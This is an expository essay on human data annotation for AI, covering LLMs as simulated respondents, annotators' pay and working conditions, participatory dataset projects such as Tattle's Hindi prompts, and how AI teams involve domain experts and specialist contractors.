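Researchers sometimes want an annotator's own opinion, and some have tried to get it from *simulated respondents*, which are language models told to answer as a person of a certain age, sex or background. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give two reasons to expect these models to misrepresent the people they imitate. First, online text seldom states who wrote it, so a model told to answer as a blind person draws on what sighted people write about blindness as well as on what blind people write. Second, training favours the most likely words, so the model tends to repeat a group's typical answer where real members would differ. The researchers found both problems when they compared four models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities.

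Flattening can distort the overall result even when a model correctly identifies each group's majority view. In the invented example, 30% of group A and 80% of group B found a comment abusive. If a model always gave each group's most likely answer, every simulated member of A would say "not abusive" and every simulated member of B would say "abusive". In a pool that is 80% A and 20% B, the share calling the comment abusive would fall from the true 40% to 20%.

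Giving a model more information about a person may not help much. The tutoring study prompted models to imitate individual experts, using material that included the experts' own writing and doctoral dissertations. This changed the labels little, and much less than switching to another company's model did.

A model can pass a test for replacing human annotators overall but fail it for one demographic group. Omar and colleagues used chatbot conversations that a varied group of Americans had rated for safety. Four models passed when the raters were treated as a single pool, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latino raters. The groups are small, so those failures may partly reflect uncertainty. But the tests favour majority opinion. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when annotators choose between categories, a model gets a perfect score on their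 measure by always giving the majority's answer, which would leave out minority views. Both teams offer modified tests for researchers who want to preserve those views.

Better models could simulate people's answers more accurately, especially if developers trained them on how groups' answers vary as well as on typical answers. A company that needs only a rough forecast of its customers' reactions might then be satisfied with simulated ones. But opinions change, so it would have to keep asking real people to check whether the forecasts were still right.

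Some requesters use simulated respondents without knowing it. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and others paid crowdworkers to summarise scientific abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. Only 44 workers took part, and summarising is an especially tempting task to give to a model. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for their own crowdworkers and added checks for bots. Secret use of AI raises the identity problem again for requesters who want workers' own opinions, while those who want only correct labels have mostly overpaid for them. It also undermines studies that compare models with crowdworkers, since some of the supposedly human answers may come from a model.

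### Who sets the standard

Suppose a future model could apply any definition of abuse perfectly and predict exactly how a website's members would vote on each comment. It could also draft a policy, list the cases the policy overlooks and estimate how many members would support it. Very little of the work would then require human skill, but the members could still object that nobody had asked them, just as voters would object if an accurate opinion poll replaced an election.

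They might let the model decide, as two companies might let an arbitrator settle a dispute. The model's authority would then come from their consent, which they could withdraw. A small site might reasonably do this to spare its members repeated arguments about moderation. In either case, improving the model would not settle who has the right to choose the rule.

This form of the fifth premise holds up best, but it does little to protect annotators' jobs. A contractor who applies the manager's guidelines has no more right to decide what counts as abuse than a model does. It is not obvious that the manager has a strong claim to decide either, or that a few developers do when they write principles for a chatbot with millions of users. If the members should have the final say, the site has to consult them about the rule. It can then use whichever annotator applies that rule best, human or not.

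## Working conditions and ethical principles

The manager's contractors on the abuse project have to apply the rule to thousands of comments, no matter who writes it, and somebody else sets their speed and wage. The sixth premise of the human-centred argument is that such conditions shape annotators' judgement. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who spent time in annotation companies or interviewed people who work in them.

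### The client's meaning prevails

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied two companies that annotate images for clients. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia company used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers spent several weeks at the two companies in 2019 and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at other annotation companies and engineers in Berlin who use labelled images. The German research ministry funded the study.

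One client in Sofia wanted the faces in people's phone photographs labelled by sex, age and "ethnicity", with the options Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican for the last. There was no separate option for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the annotators came from. When the researchers asked how anyone could tell such things from a photograph, Ali, who managed the project, zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said that everything was clear. None of the annotators had asked him any questions about the task.

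In Buenos Aires, a potential client let annotators invent their own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. The annotators argued about whether an SUV was a car, but mostly they tried to guess what the client would want. A reviewer named Elisabeth remembered an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she then concluded that she had been wrong all along.

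Miceli and colleagues argue that researchers worry too much about annotators' personal biases and too little about the people who give the instructions. In the companies they studied, "quality" meant doing what the client expected. This can be reasonable, since a client who wants a rule applied consistently needs annotators to follow it. But the annotators, who were best placed to notice a strange list of ethnicities, had little reason to mention it, and one company's founder thought clients would not want to spend money on such questions.

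### Rising targets and skipped tasks

For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 industry experts who manage annotation in several countries, and 12 practitioners who use the resulting data. All three researchers worked at Google, which buys annotation. The annotators all had degrees, mostly in engineering, and most labelled images for self-driving cars.

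The annotators' companies commonly raised the daily target as soon as most workers could meet it. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Another said the target was the same for drawing boxes as for semantic segmentation, which means marking everything in an image pixel by pixel and takes much longer. Correcting rejected work did not count towards the target. Companies in a hurry sometimes skipped the training for a new project.

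One annotator's team labelled the grass beside roads, but the client rejected the work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel. The guidelines had not mentioned this distinction, and many images were too unclear to show it. The annotator pointed out that the distinction did not matter when a fence stood beside the road, because the car would never get that close, but his superiors dismissed this as laziness.

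Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Making Data Work Count*, observed annotators at two Indian centres for 160 hours in 2022 and spoke to 30 annotators, 8 team leads and 7 managers. The company that ran the centres was a partner in the research and wanted to learn about its own practices. The centres set hourly targets by having annotators try out a new task for about an hour, but clients could push for more. On one mapping project, the trial suggested 50 tasks an hour and the client wanted 60 to 70. A one-hour trial can't show how tired people get after weeks of the same task.

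Managers gave each annotator an overall score from 1 to 4, based on productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". Goodwill included compliance and how often someone asked for time off. These scores affected the labels. An annotator named Teju had to decide whether two products in an online shop were the same, but neither she nor her colleagues could tell whether one of the products was a film or a video game. A colleague advised her to skip it, because they would get a lecture if their accuracy dropped.

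Suppose a batch has 900 easy items, which annotators label correctly 99% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which they label correctly 60% of the time. If they label all 1,000, their accuracy is 95.1%. If they skip the hard items, their accuracy rises to 99%, but the client gets no labels for the cases a model is most likely to get wrong.

### Whether worse conditions mean worse labels

These studies are good evidence that working conditions change what annotators record, because the researchers could trace how this happens. The studies can't show how often it happens or how many wrong labels result. None of the three teams checked labels against correct answers or compared them with labels made under better conditions. Wang and colleagues couldn't watch anyone work because of the pandemic. In Sofia, several annotators spoke too little English to answer in depth.

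Strict management may even give clients more of what they want. The practitioners in Wang and colleagues' study valued annotation companies for their balance of quality and cost, and accuracy was usually around 98% after three rounds of checks. But the client set the standard for accuracy, and by that standard the team that did not separate grass from gravel had made mistakes.

A direct test would randomly assign annotators to different conditions and compare their labels with gold labels. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran a similar test of pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using short tasks such as putting traffic-camera pictures in order. Workers who earned more per task did more tasks but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts suggested that better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they did not feel better rewarded. The experiment is weak evidence about people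 who label images all day for a year and worry about rent, but it is a reason not to assume that higher pay alone improves labels. The sixth premise has stronger support on targets, instructions and the chance to raise a problem.

### Pay, waiting and insecurity

The annotators in Buenos Aires had regular contracts and benefits, but in 2019 they earned the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, which left them far below the poverty line. Most annotators in Sofia were satisfied with their pay and flexible hours but wanted steadier work. The Indian annotators usually spent 8 to 10 hours a day on tasks, sometimes 12, and were not paid for the extra hours. They typically left after 12 to 18 months. Experience could make it harder to find the next job, because some companies preferred newcomers who cost less. Even so, many were proud of contributing to AI.

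Conditions can also be poor in rich countries. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. The union's branch for workers at Google's parent company conducted the research with TechEquity, an advocacy group. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Just over a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

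The union campaigns for these workers, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to answer its survey, so the percentages may not hold for American data workers in general. Respondents also described conditions that could affect the quality of the labels. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and more than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

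People who work through online platforms have even less security. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. It also reports that Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Outsiders can't check either statement without records of how long the tasks take. Another Scale AI platform offers specialists $30 to $50 an hour.

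*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) reports that in 2025 Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms, found that only 4 of 16 platforms paid workers at least the local minimum wage. Fairwork awards a point only where it finds clear evidence, so some of the other 12 may also have paid it.

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli helps to run, nineteen data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany have investigated their own workplaces with their colleagues. Mophat Okinyi reported on the thousands of accounts that Remotasks closed in African countries in March 2024. Alexis Chávez described how Mechanical Turk pays some workers in Amazon gift cards instead of money, which makes them more dependent on the company. Insiders notice things that a visitor would miss, but reports from nineteen people with grievances can't establish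 how common those grievances are. The sources also overlap, since Fuentes, whom AFP interviewed, is one of the nineteen.

### Disturbing material

To help an AI system learn to write autopsy reports, annotators have to label thousands of crime-scene photographs. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which has about 800 members, told AFP that they zoom in on the wounds of dead people and draw outlines around them, and that nobody offered them psychological support. In the United States, workers have sued Scale AI over unpaid wages and traumatic content, and some say they had to discuss suicide and murder with a chatbot. Scale AI would not comment on the lawsuits but said that it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time and provides a support line.

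A right to stop a task protects workers less when they need the money. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a project by four students who spoke to Turkopticon, an organisation run by Mechanical Turk workers. They heard about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide. One student said that such tasks may be the best-paid available, so people who depend on the income often feel they can't choose another.

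For the Data Workers' Inquiry, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan wrote about trauma and drug dependency among people in Nairobi who moderated content for Meta. Moderators decide what stays on a site, a job that overlaps with annotation but is different from it. Help can be hard to get in richer countries too. Only 23% of the American workers in the union's survey had health insurance from their employer. This evidence shows that the work harms some people, but it is not enough to estimate what share of annotators it harms.

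### Principles and their hard cases

Several groups have proposed rules for treating data workers better. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, publishes guidelines for requesters. Fairwork publishes the principles behind its ratings, and researchers have made proposals of their own. Most of the proposals seem uncontroversial in general terms, but applying them can cause disagreement.

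Partnership on AI asks requesters to pay every worker at least a local living wage, while Fairwork's basic threshold is the local minimum wage. The reason is that people should be able to live on what they earn. But a local standard lets a requester pay a Kenyan a fraction of what an American gets for the same work. Equal pay seems fairer, but it removes one of the main reasons to hire in Kenya.

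*Knowing the purpose.* Miceli and colleagues want documentation to state whose product the labels serve and who settled disagreements. In Wang and colleagues' study, only one of the 12 practitioners worked for a company that actively told annotators what their labels had achieved. Annotators who know the purpose can make better decisions about unclear cases, and they can refuse to help build something they oppose. In the union's survey, 54% of respondents were worried about AI and surveillance. But knowing the purpose can also influence the labels. Ali's team in Sofia graded damage to cars, apparently for a tool that would process insurance claims. An annotator who knew this might exaggerate the damage to help the drivers. Telling annotators afterwards would avoid the problem, but by then they could no longer refuse.

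*Protection from harm.* In 2021, Boaz Shmueli and others argued that language researchers who use crowdworkers consider fair pay but neglect other risks, such as psychological harm and loss of privacy. They compared crowdworkers to the subjects of other research, whose consent and safety an ethics board would consider. The Stanford students recommended advance warnings, the option to move to less disturbing work, support for those affected, and software that blurs graphic images. Blurring works when an annotator only has to recognise that an image is violent, but not when they have to outline a wound. Shorter sessions and counselling may reduce the harm, but somebody still has to look at the photographs, so the requester has to ask whether the product justifies the remaining harm.

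*A channel for objections.* Partnership on AI recommends clear and regular communication with workers. Fairwork also wants workers to be able to appeal decisions such as a closed account. The annotator who complained about the gravel had a good argument, but nobody would consider it. He might still have been wrong, since the client could have had another use for the labels that he didn't know about. A requester should therefore answer annotators' objections but need not always agree with them. If an objection succeeds halfway through a project, someone also has to pay for correcting the earlier labels.

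*Credit.* DAIR's *Documentation & accountability*, a short statement by an independent research institute, calls for treating data workers as "knowledgeable builders of AI systems". These workers deserve recognition, and it might help them find better work. Only one of Wang and colleagues' 25 annotators had moved into data science, and he did so because of online courses, not his annotation experience. Public credit can be dangerous, though. People who label hate speech may not want its writers to know their names, so a requester should ask before naming them and could offer a private reference instead.

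*Consent and ownership.* DAIR also objects to taking data without permission and wants developers to collect only what a particular model needs. Consent matters especially when workers supply something of their own, such as the pictures of their feet that James Mojez Oyange writes about for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Some communities have written licences, including the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License and the Kaitiakitanga License, to discourage companies from taking data in their languages and giving nothing back. Withdrawal is difficult because deleting someone's contribution from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it. And if five people wrote an example together, deleting it when one of them withdraws would also remove the work of the other four.

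Fairwork asks platforms to let workers organise and to deal with the bodies that represent them. In October 2025, the Data Labelers Association was about to publish a code of conduct for the large platforms. Workers should have some say in the targets they have to meet. They have a weaker claim to decide what the labels mean, which on the abuse project is arguably up to the site's members.

### Tattle and its 2,000 prompts

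Tattle, an Indian civic-technology organisation that makes datasets for dealing with online abuse, has tried to follow most of these principles at once. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues followed its work for eight months in 2024 and interviewed 12 of its staff and contributors. They ask whether data work can be *reparative*, meaning that it helps right the wrongs done to the people most affected by online harm. A British public research council funded co-author Taylor's contribution, and co-author Wang works at Google. The lead researcher helped Tattle define the project's subject matter and develop its principles for pay, so the account comes from inside the project.

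MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for AI, chose Tattle for a pilot project. The project was to write 2,000 Hindi prompts to test whether language models respond safely on hate and sex-related crimes. Machine translation of English prompts would have been cheaper, but it could miss insults and stereotypes specific to India. Tattle invited 23 people who used Hindi every day, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists. All of them had experienced such harms or worked closely with people who had.

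They met online for six workshops of 90 minutes each. In small groups, they discussed reported crimes and common prejudices, then wrote prompts or left the writing to others. Anyone uncomfortable with shared documents could contribute by talking. To limit exposure, Tattle held no more than one workshop a week and opened the documents only during the sessions. It also arranged counselling with therapists trained to deal with trauma.

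Contributors could question the categories they were filling. They argued that the prompts should deal with sexual violence rather than "sex-related crimes". In a related project, which listed more than 650 slurs in four languages, contributors pointed out that some sexual insults also demean sex work as an occupation, and suggested adding "profession" as a category.

Pay was harder to settle. Tattle regarded its contributors as experts, so a minimum wage seemed too little, but it found hardly any guidance on what would be enough. It chose 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour for everyone, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. Fewer people attended than it had budgeted for, so it shared out the remaining money, which added 932 rupees per workshop and brought the rate to about 1,820 rupees an hour.

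Most contributors were satisfied with the payment. One, an assistant professor, described it as a gift or a prize, but added that people with less money might see it differently. A technology-policy consultant who had contributed to an earlier project declined to join this one because they expected higher pay. All contributors were paid equally, although some had permanent jobs and others lived on short contracts. Even someone who attended all six workshops would have earned only about $180. The case is therefore a better guide to paying occasional advisers than to paying people who annotate for a living.

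Tattle also learned that its approach looked expensive to funders, who were unlikely to pay for a larger dataset. Paying all 23 contributors to attend every workshop would have cost about $4,200, or $2.10 per prompt, excluding counselling and staff time. The founder of another data company told the researchers that new firms quote very low prices to win contracts, so companies that want to pay fairly lose out.

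Tattle also had to consider who should control its datasets. It wanted social media companies to use the list of slurs, because they rarely have the expertise to deal with abuse in Indian languages. If Tattle gave the list away, companies that had neglected the problem would benefit from the contributors' work for free. If it charged them, it would have to decide whether the contributors should get royalties, and it would start to look like any other data supplier. It also had to consider whether contributors could forbid particular uses of what they had written.

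Most contributors did not want to make these decisions and thought Tattle should make them. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence and did not consider online abuse their biggest problem. When the researchers pressed them, most preferred to let the platforms have the data, even for free. One said this was unfair, but refusing to deal with the large companies was not an option. Another contributor, who had been involved earlier as a researcher, objected to the licensing terms and wanted more independence and control. Tattle valued her criticism, but she was the exception. Tattle has not yet found a way to govern the datasets collectively.

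Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that including people's experience in a dataset does not repair the harm they suffered. Repairing it would require the people affected to have the power to hold companies to account. The study does not test whether the Hindi prompts expose more failures than translated prompts would, so funders still lack the evidence most likely to persuade them.

### Workshops on news about murdered women

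Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, describe a similar but more international attempt. They wanted to know whether technology could improve news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The researchers came from three universities and a project that records killings of women in Uruguay. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries helped label harmful and constructive ways of reporting.

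The researchers held the first workshop in three languages to produce one list of categories for everybody, but this proved impractical. "Passionate outburst", an example of sensational language, was translated as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse such murders. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers then held separate workshops in Spanish and English and aimed for what they call *tactical consensus*, a negotiated agreement that is good enough for a particular purpose and place. This worked better in Spanish, since most of those participants came from Latin America. The English speakers came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and found it harder to agree on categories that suited them all.

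Like Tattle, the team treated discussion as part of the work and let people choose how much to do. It was less consistent about pay. The 50 people at the first workshop received nothing, partly because 113 had registered and the universities would have struggled to pay that many. Participants in the later workshops received $60, or $100 if they led a group. Twenty-eight people then labelled articles at home for a basic payment of $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled more articles. Someone who labelled a single article earned $40, while the person who labelled 60 earned at most $190, or about $3 per article.

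The researchers considered asking participants how to divide the money. They decided against it because budgets and university rules left little to decide, and they did not want to burden people with a consultation that could change nothing. This was considerate, but it also meant that the researchers kept control of pay in a project devoted to sharing power. The participants' feedback was mostly positive, though the researchers acknowledge that participants may have withheld some criticism.

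Neither project shows that this way of working could replace an annotation company. The 28 people who worked at home labelled about 430 articles, counting each article once for every person who labelled it. Large projects at the Indian centres produced more than 50,000 annotations a day. The tasks were very different, but a requester who needs millions of labels can't discuss each one in a group. Workshops are more practical for deciding on the categories, which other annotators or a model could then apply. The participants in both projects also cared about the cause, and Gao and colleagues say that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier.

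### Jobs, power and the appeal to quality

One objection to higher pay is that some annotators may lose their jobs. Suppose a client employs 100 annotators at $2 an hour and, when required to pay $3, keeps only 80. The group's total pay rises from $200 to $240 an hour, but 20 people now earn nothing and may have no better alternative. Language models increase this risk because they can do much routine labelling far more cheaply.

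One reply is that requesters can often afford to pay more. In a 2020 study of Mechanical Turk, the economist Arindrajit Dube and others estimated that a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the available workers. A requester with that much power can pay well below what the work is worth to it, so a moderate raise need not make the work unprofitable. But the estimate predates capable AI annotators. The reply is now most convincing where a requester needs people rather than models, as Tattle did. It is least convincing for routine labels that a model can supply just as well, where low pay may only delay the loss of the jobs.

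A company that raises pay on its own can lose contracts to cheaper rivals. A minimum pay rate for all suppliers, imposed by large clients or governments, would prevent this. Several of the other principles, such as warning workers about disturbing images or telling them what the labels are for, cost so little that they hardly threaten jobs.

Another objection is that participation may not give participants any more power. Gao and colleagues mention the danger of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people for show without letting them decide anything important. Tattle's contributors could influence a category, but they could not make a platform use the dataset or remove abuse. Still, that influence was real, though limited, and most of the contributors did not want the further responsibility of governing the data. What participants can change or stop is a better test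 of participation than how many of them took part. Participants in the feminicide project, for example, had a real say over categories but no say over pay.

Finally, better data is a weak reason for treating people fairly, because it no longer applies when an experiment like Mason and Watts's finds no gain in accuracy. Defenders of this argument can reply that it persuades managers who are unmoved by moral arguments, and that it works well for some problems. For example, a client who learns that annotators skip difficult items to protect their scores has a selfish reason to change the scoring. The argument is much less useful to Kanyugi and his colleagues, who might outline every wound perfectly and still need protection from what they have to look at.

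## How AI projects are staffed

The human-centred argument implies that a project that depends on domain knowledge needs to hire people with that knowledge while the team is still choosing the problem, and to give them enough authority to change the plan. In the papers that Díaz and Smith reviewed, however, experts rarely helped to formulate the problem.

### Buying labels or keeping annotators

A requester can buy annotation as a service or treat annotators as long-term collaborators. Buying suits work with settled guidelines. A supplier can assign 200 people this month and none the next, and the requester doesn't pay when there is no work. But annotators' questions have to pass through the supplier's managers, and when the contract ends, the requester loses whatever the annotators have learned about the task.

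If the manager of the abuse project kept the same six contractors for two years, they would remember why she wrote the rule on sarcasm and could tell her when a new insult appeared. They would also cost more, and their judgements might become too similar, as may have happened with the returning annotators in the project on mental health stigma. One compromise is to have a small permanent team handle the guidelines and difficult cases, and a supplier or an AI annotator do the rest.

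A permanent job doesn't guarantee influence. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli traced the history of a data team at an AI start-up in India. The team's relations with the "core" technical staff kept its work hidden, and as the company codified more of that work, it valued the team less. Such devaluation is hard to avoid entirely, because the written rules that make labels consistent also make annotators easier to replace.

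### Experts as data collectors

People with years of training can end up in the same position. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers relied on domain experts such as farmers and radiologists, but treated them as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, developers blamed the experts, whom they saw as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them through methods such as surveillance and gamification (using game-like features such as points to motivate people).

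Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this *deskilling*, because the work uses little of what the experts know. Suppose a health worker records the same weight for every baby she visits. She may be making the numbers up, or her scales may be broken. A developer who tracks her movements by phone will learn whether she made the visits, but not whether her scales work. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want developers to enrol people like her as full technical experts who help create the datasets and the models.

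The interviews are good evidence of how these developers saw experts, but weaker evidence of how the experts behaved, since some people do falsify records. They also can't be used to estimate how much better the data would have been if the work had been organized differently. The essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* attributes the developers' attitude to a wider belief that models can learn nearly everything from data, and that experts are therefore needed only to label it.

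Some projects give experts a larger role. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) draws on interviews with 10 developers and 7 domain experts. These experts told developers what users needed, coordinated deployment and monitored the system in use. The researchers had looked for people with such responsibilities, so the study doesn't show how common this arrangement is.

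### Two projects at a fashion company

Developers may fail to learn from experts even when they want to. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, compare two projects at a large fashion company they call Weave, where they did fieldwork from 2019 to 2023. In both projects, the same developers used the same methods and could not order anyone to talk to them.

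In the allocation project, the developers wanted to improve how Weave distributed about 5,000 products a week among 180 stores. The ten allocators who made these decisions reported to one manager, who told them to offer the developers times for interviews. The allocators described their work in much the same way, and all complained that the sales forecasts were poor. The developers built a better forecasting model and connected it to the interface the allocators already used. In a 2021 trial, the tool improved allocation decisions, and by early 2022 all the allocators had it.

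The scheduling project was about how many staff each store should have at work. Nobody supervised all 180 store managers directly, so the developers had to go through regional and district managers to reach each one. They chose nine store managers but were able to speak to just five. On a visit to a store in Los Angeles, they waited half an hour and then saw only an assistant manager, because the manager was busy with a window display.

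The people they did reach disagreed about what made a good schedule. The finance team wanted to keep payroll below a set share of sales, and district managers wanted staffing to follow the number of visitors. Store managers cared most about giving their senior staff a full 40 hours, to keep them motivated. Finance had already supplied a spreadsheet that capped each store's hours, but one manager had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the cap was 1,814. Another admitted to changing the inputs until the spreadsheet gave the right percentage.

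The developers eventually built the tool that finance wanted, mainly because finance had been the most helpful. The tool made no difference in a trial at 20 stores, as most of the developers had expected, and executives scrapped it in November 2023.

Narayanan and colleagues explain the contrast by three conditions:

| Condition | Allocation | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| *Jurisdictional clarity*: one group controls the task, under a clear line of managers | Allocators decided alone | Three groups had a say |
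| *Task centrality*: the task is at the core of the experts' job | Allocators did little else | Store managers had many more pressing duties |
| *Task enactment homogeneity*: the experts all do the task in a similar way | A few allocators could speak for all ten | Practice varied with a store's size, its customers and its manager's experience |

The allocation project met all three conditions and the scheduling project met none, so nobody can tell from these two projects which condition mattered most. The allocation problem also suited machine learning unusually well. But the conditions are easy to check before a project starts, and they explain why a team can follow all the textbook advice on interviewing users and still learn little.

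Narayanan and colleagues suggest giving developers some formal authority, for instance by setting a deadline for experts to answer meeting requests. A company could instead appoint go-betweens, such as product managers, with some authority over the experts. Either remedy would have got the developers into more stores, but Weave's executives would still have had to decide whether a schedule should save money or keep senior staff happy, since interviews could not settle that question.

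The project's success also hurt the allocators who made it possible. One had told the developers that with perfect forecasts "you wouldn't need us anymore", and by the end of 2023 Weave employed about half as many allocators as before. They had cooperated readily, apparently because they expected the tool to improve the main part of their job. Before asking for that kind of help, a company should at least tell people what it intends to do if the tool works.

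### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

Even when experts are willing and easy to reach, a team may struggle to use their time well. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a study of three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in 2025 and observed 70.8 hours of its work. The experts were mainly consultants from the university's teaching centre, who normally advise lecturers in person. The researchers identified four practices.

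The developers wanted recordings of real consultations, but recording would have discouraged lecturers from speaking openly. They staged some conversations with four participants, but the transcripts needed too much cleaning. Finally, they had a language model play a lecturer asking for advice and paid 18 experts by the hour to type replies, which produced more than 130 dialogues.

The experts' dialogues were too few to train the chatbot, so the team augmented them with 1,000 artificial dialogues modelled on the originals. The team had no time to check the artificial dialogues directly and looked only at the chatbot's output after training.

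The developers used online guides to draft criteria for good advice, but found the criteria too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each, which took nine hours of expert time in total. The experts made the wording more precise. They made only small edits, though, because they couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected an AI grader's scores. Some lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria.

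The team first asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but the experts found it tedious to read whole conversations and justify every score. The developers then took over, believing they had a reasonable idea by then of how the experts would judge, and also used an AI grader. They considered a criterion less important if most scores on it were perfect, because it didn't help them compare models. That makes sense for choosing between two models but is risky as a check on quality, because a criterion about protecting lecturers' confidences, for example, would still matter if both models met it.

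Each of these decisions was reasonable when time was short, but together they moved the work away from the experts. By the end, the chatbot was learning from imitations of the experts' dialogues, and developers were rating its answers in place of the experts. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether this made the chatbot's advice worse.

The experts also got tired. One worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and managed only two or three conversations, because the simulated lecturer kept raising similar problems. This expert picked the more interesting ones to stay engaged, which could leave too few examples of routine questions. Speaking instead of typing might have helped.

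Some experts worried about who would own their knowledge once it became training data. One joked about giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system meant to take the expert's job. Most doubted that a chatbot could replace them, because lecturers bring them problems that could damage a career and need to trust whoever is listening. They were comfortable taking part because colleagues ran the project, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company.

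Szymanski and colleagues conclude that teams need tools that capture experts' reasoning as well as their answers. They say experts need recognition for this new kind of work and enough training in AI to understand what they are contributing to. Experts should also know in advance how a team will use their knowledge. The researchers suggest that a licence could restrict that use to research or to one organisation, and that payment could include authorship or a share of the rights to what the system later produces. They observed only one team at one university, where experts had unusual reasons to trust the developers.

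### The market for specialists

Many specialists who train AI have no such relationship with the developer, because they work through companies such as Mercor. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody announced in November that investors had put in $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). According to Riley (*Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, 2026), that was double its October 2025 valuation, and part of the money bought shares from employees.

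Foody claims that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train models. But Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, which is 0.6% of five million. The larger figure probably includes many people who have little or no work at any given time.

Mercor depends on a few customers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose models. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor had already lost Meta's business because of a data breach.

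Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 33% in the second quarter, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. If that forecast is right, contractors' share will have to fall below 44%. This could happen without lower hourly pay, because Mercor also plans to sell more software in which AI agents can practise.

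Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for some physicists and $120 for software engineers. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares typical rates across platforms. On 4 December 2026, its typical rates for law, medicine and finance roles open to Americans included $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. The category is broad, so these may be quite different jobs.

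An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income when the hours are uncertain. The Star's figures for Mercor's payments in August come to about $133 per contractor per day, or about three hours' work at $45 an hour.

Many of the workers have few better options. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one of them, a former content marketer who goes by "Katya" and blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her previous work.

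An AI system interviewed Katya, and Mercor then offered her a job on condition that she install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing chatbot questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Nobody told her who the client was or what the project was for. She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well. The project was paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. One Sunday evening she accepted another offer, which came with an online briefing 45 minutes after signing, and she worked until she had to sleep.

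Katya's story is one person's account, and Mercor may treat others better. But it shows why people train systems that could replace them. If a copywriter refuses the work, the company can hire another, so she loses the pay and her profession still faces competition from the system later.

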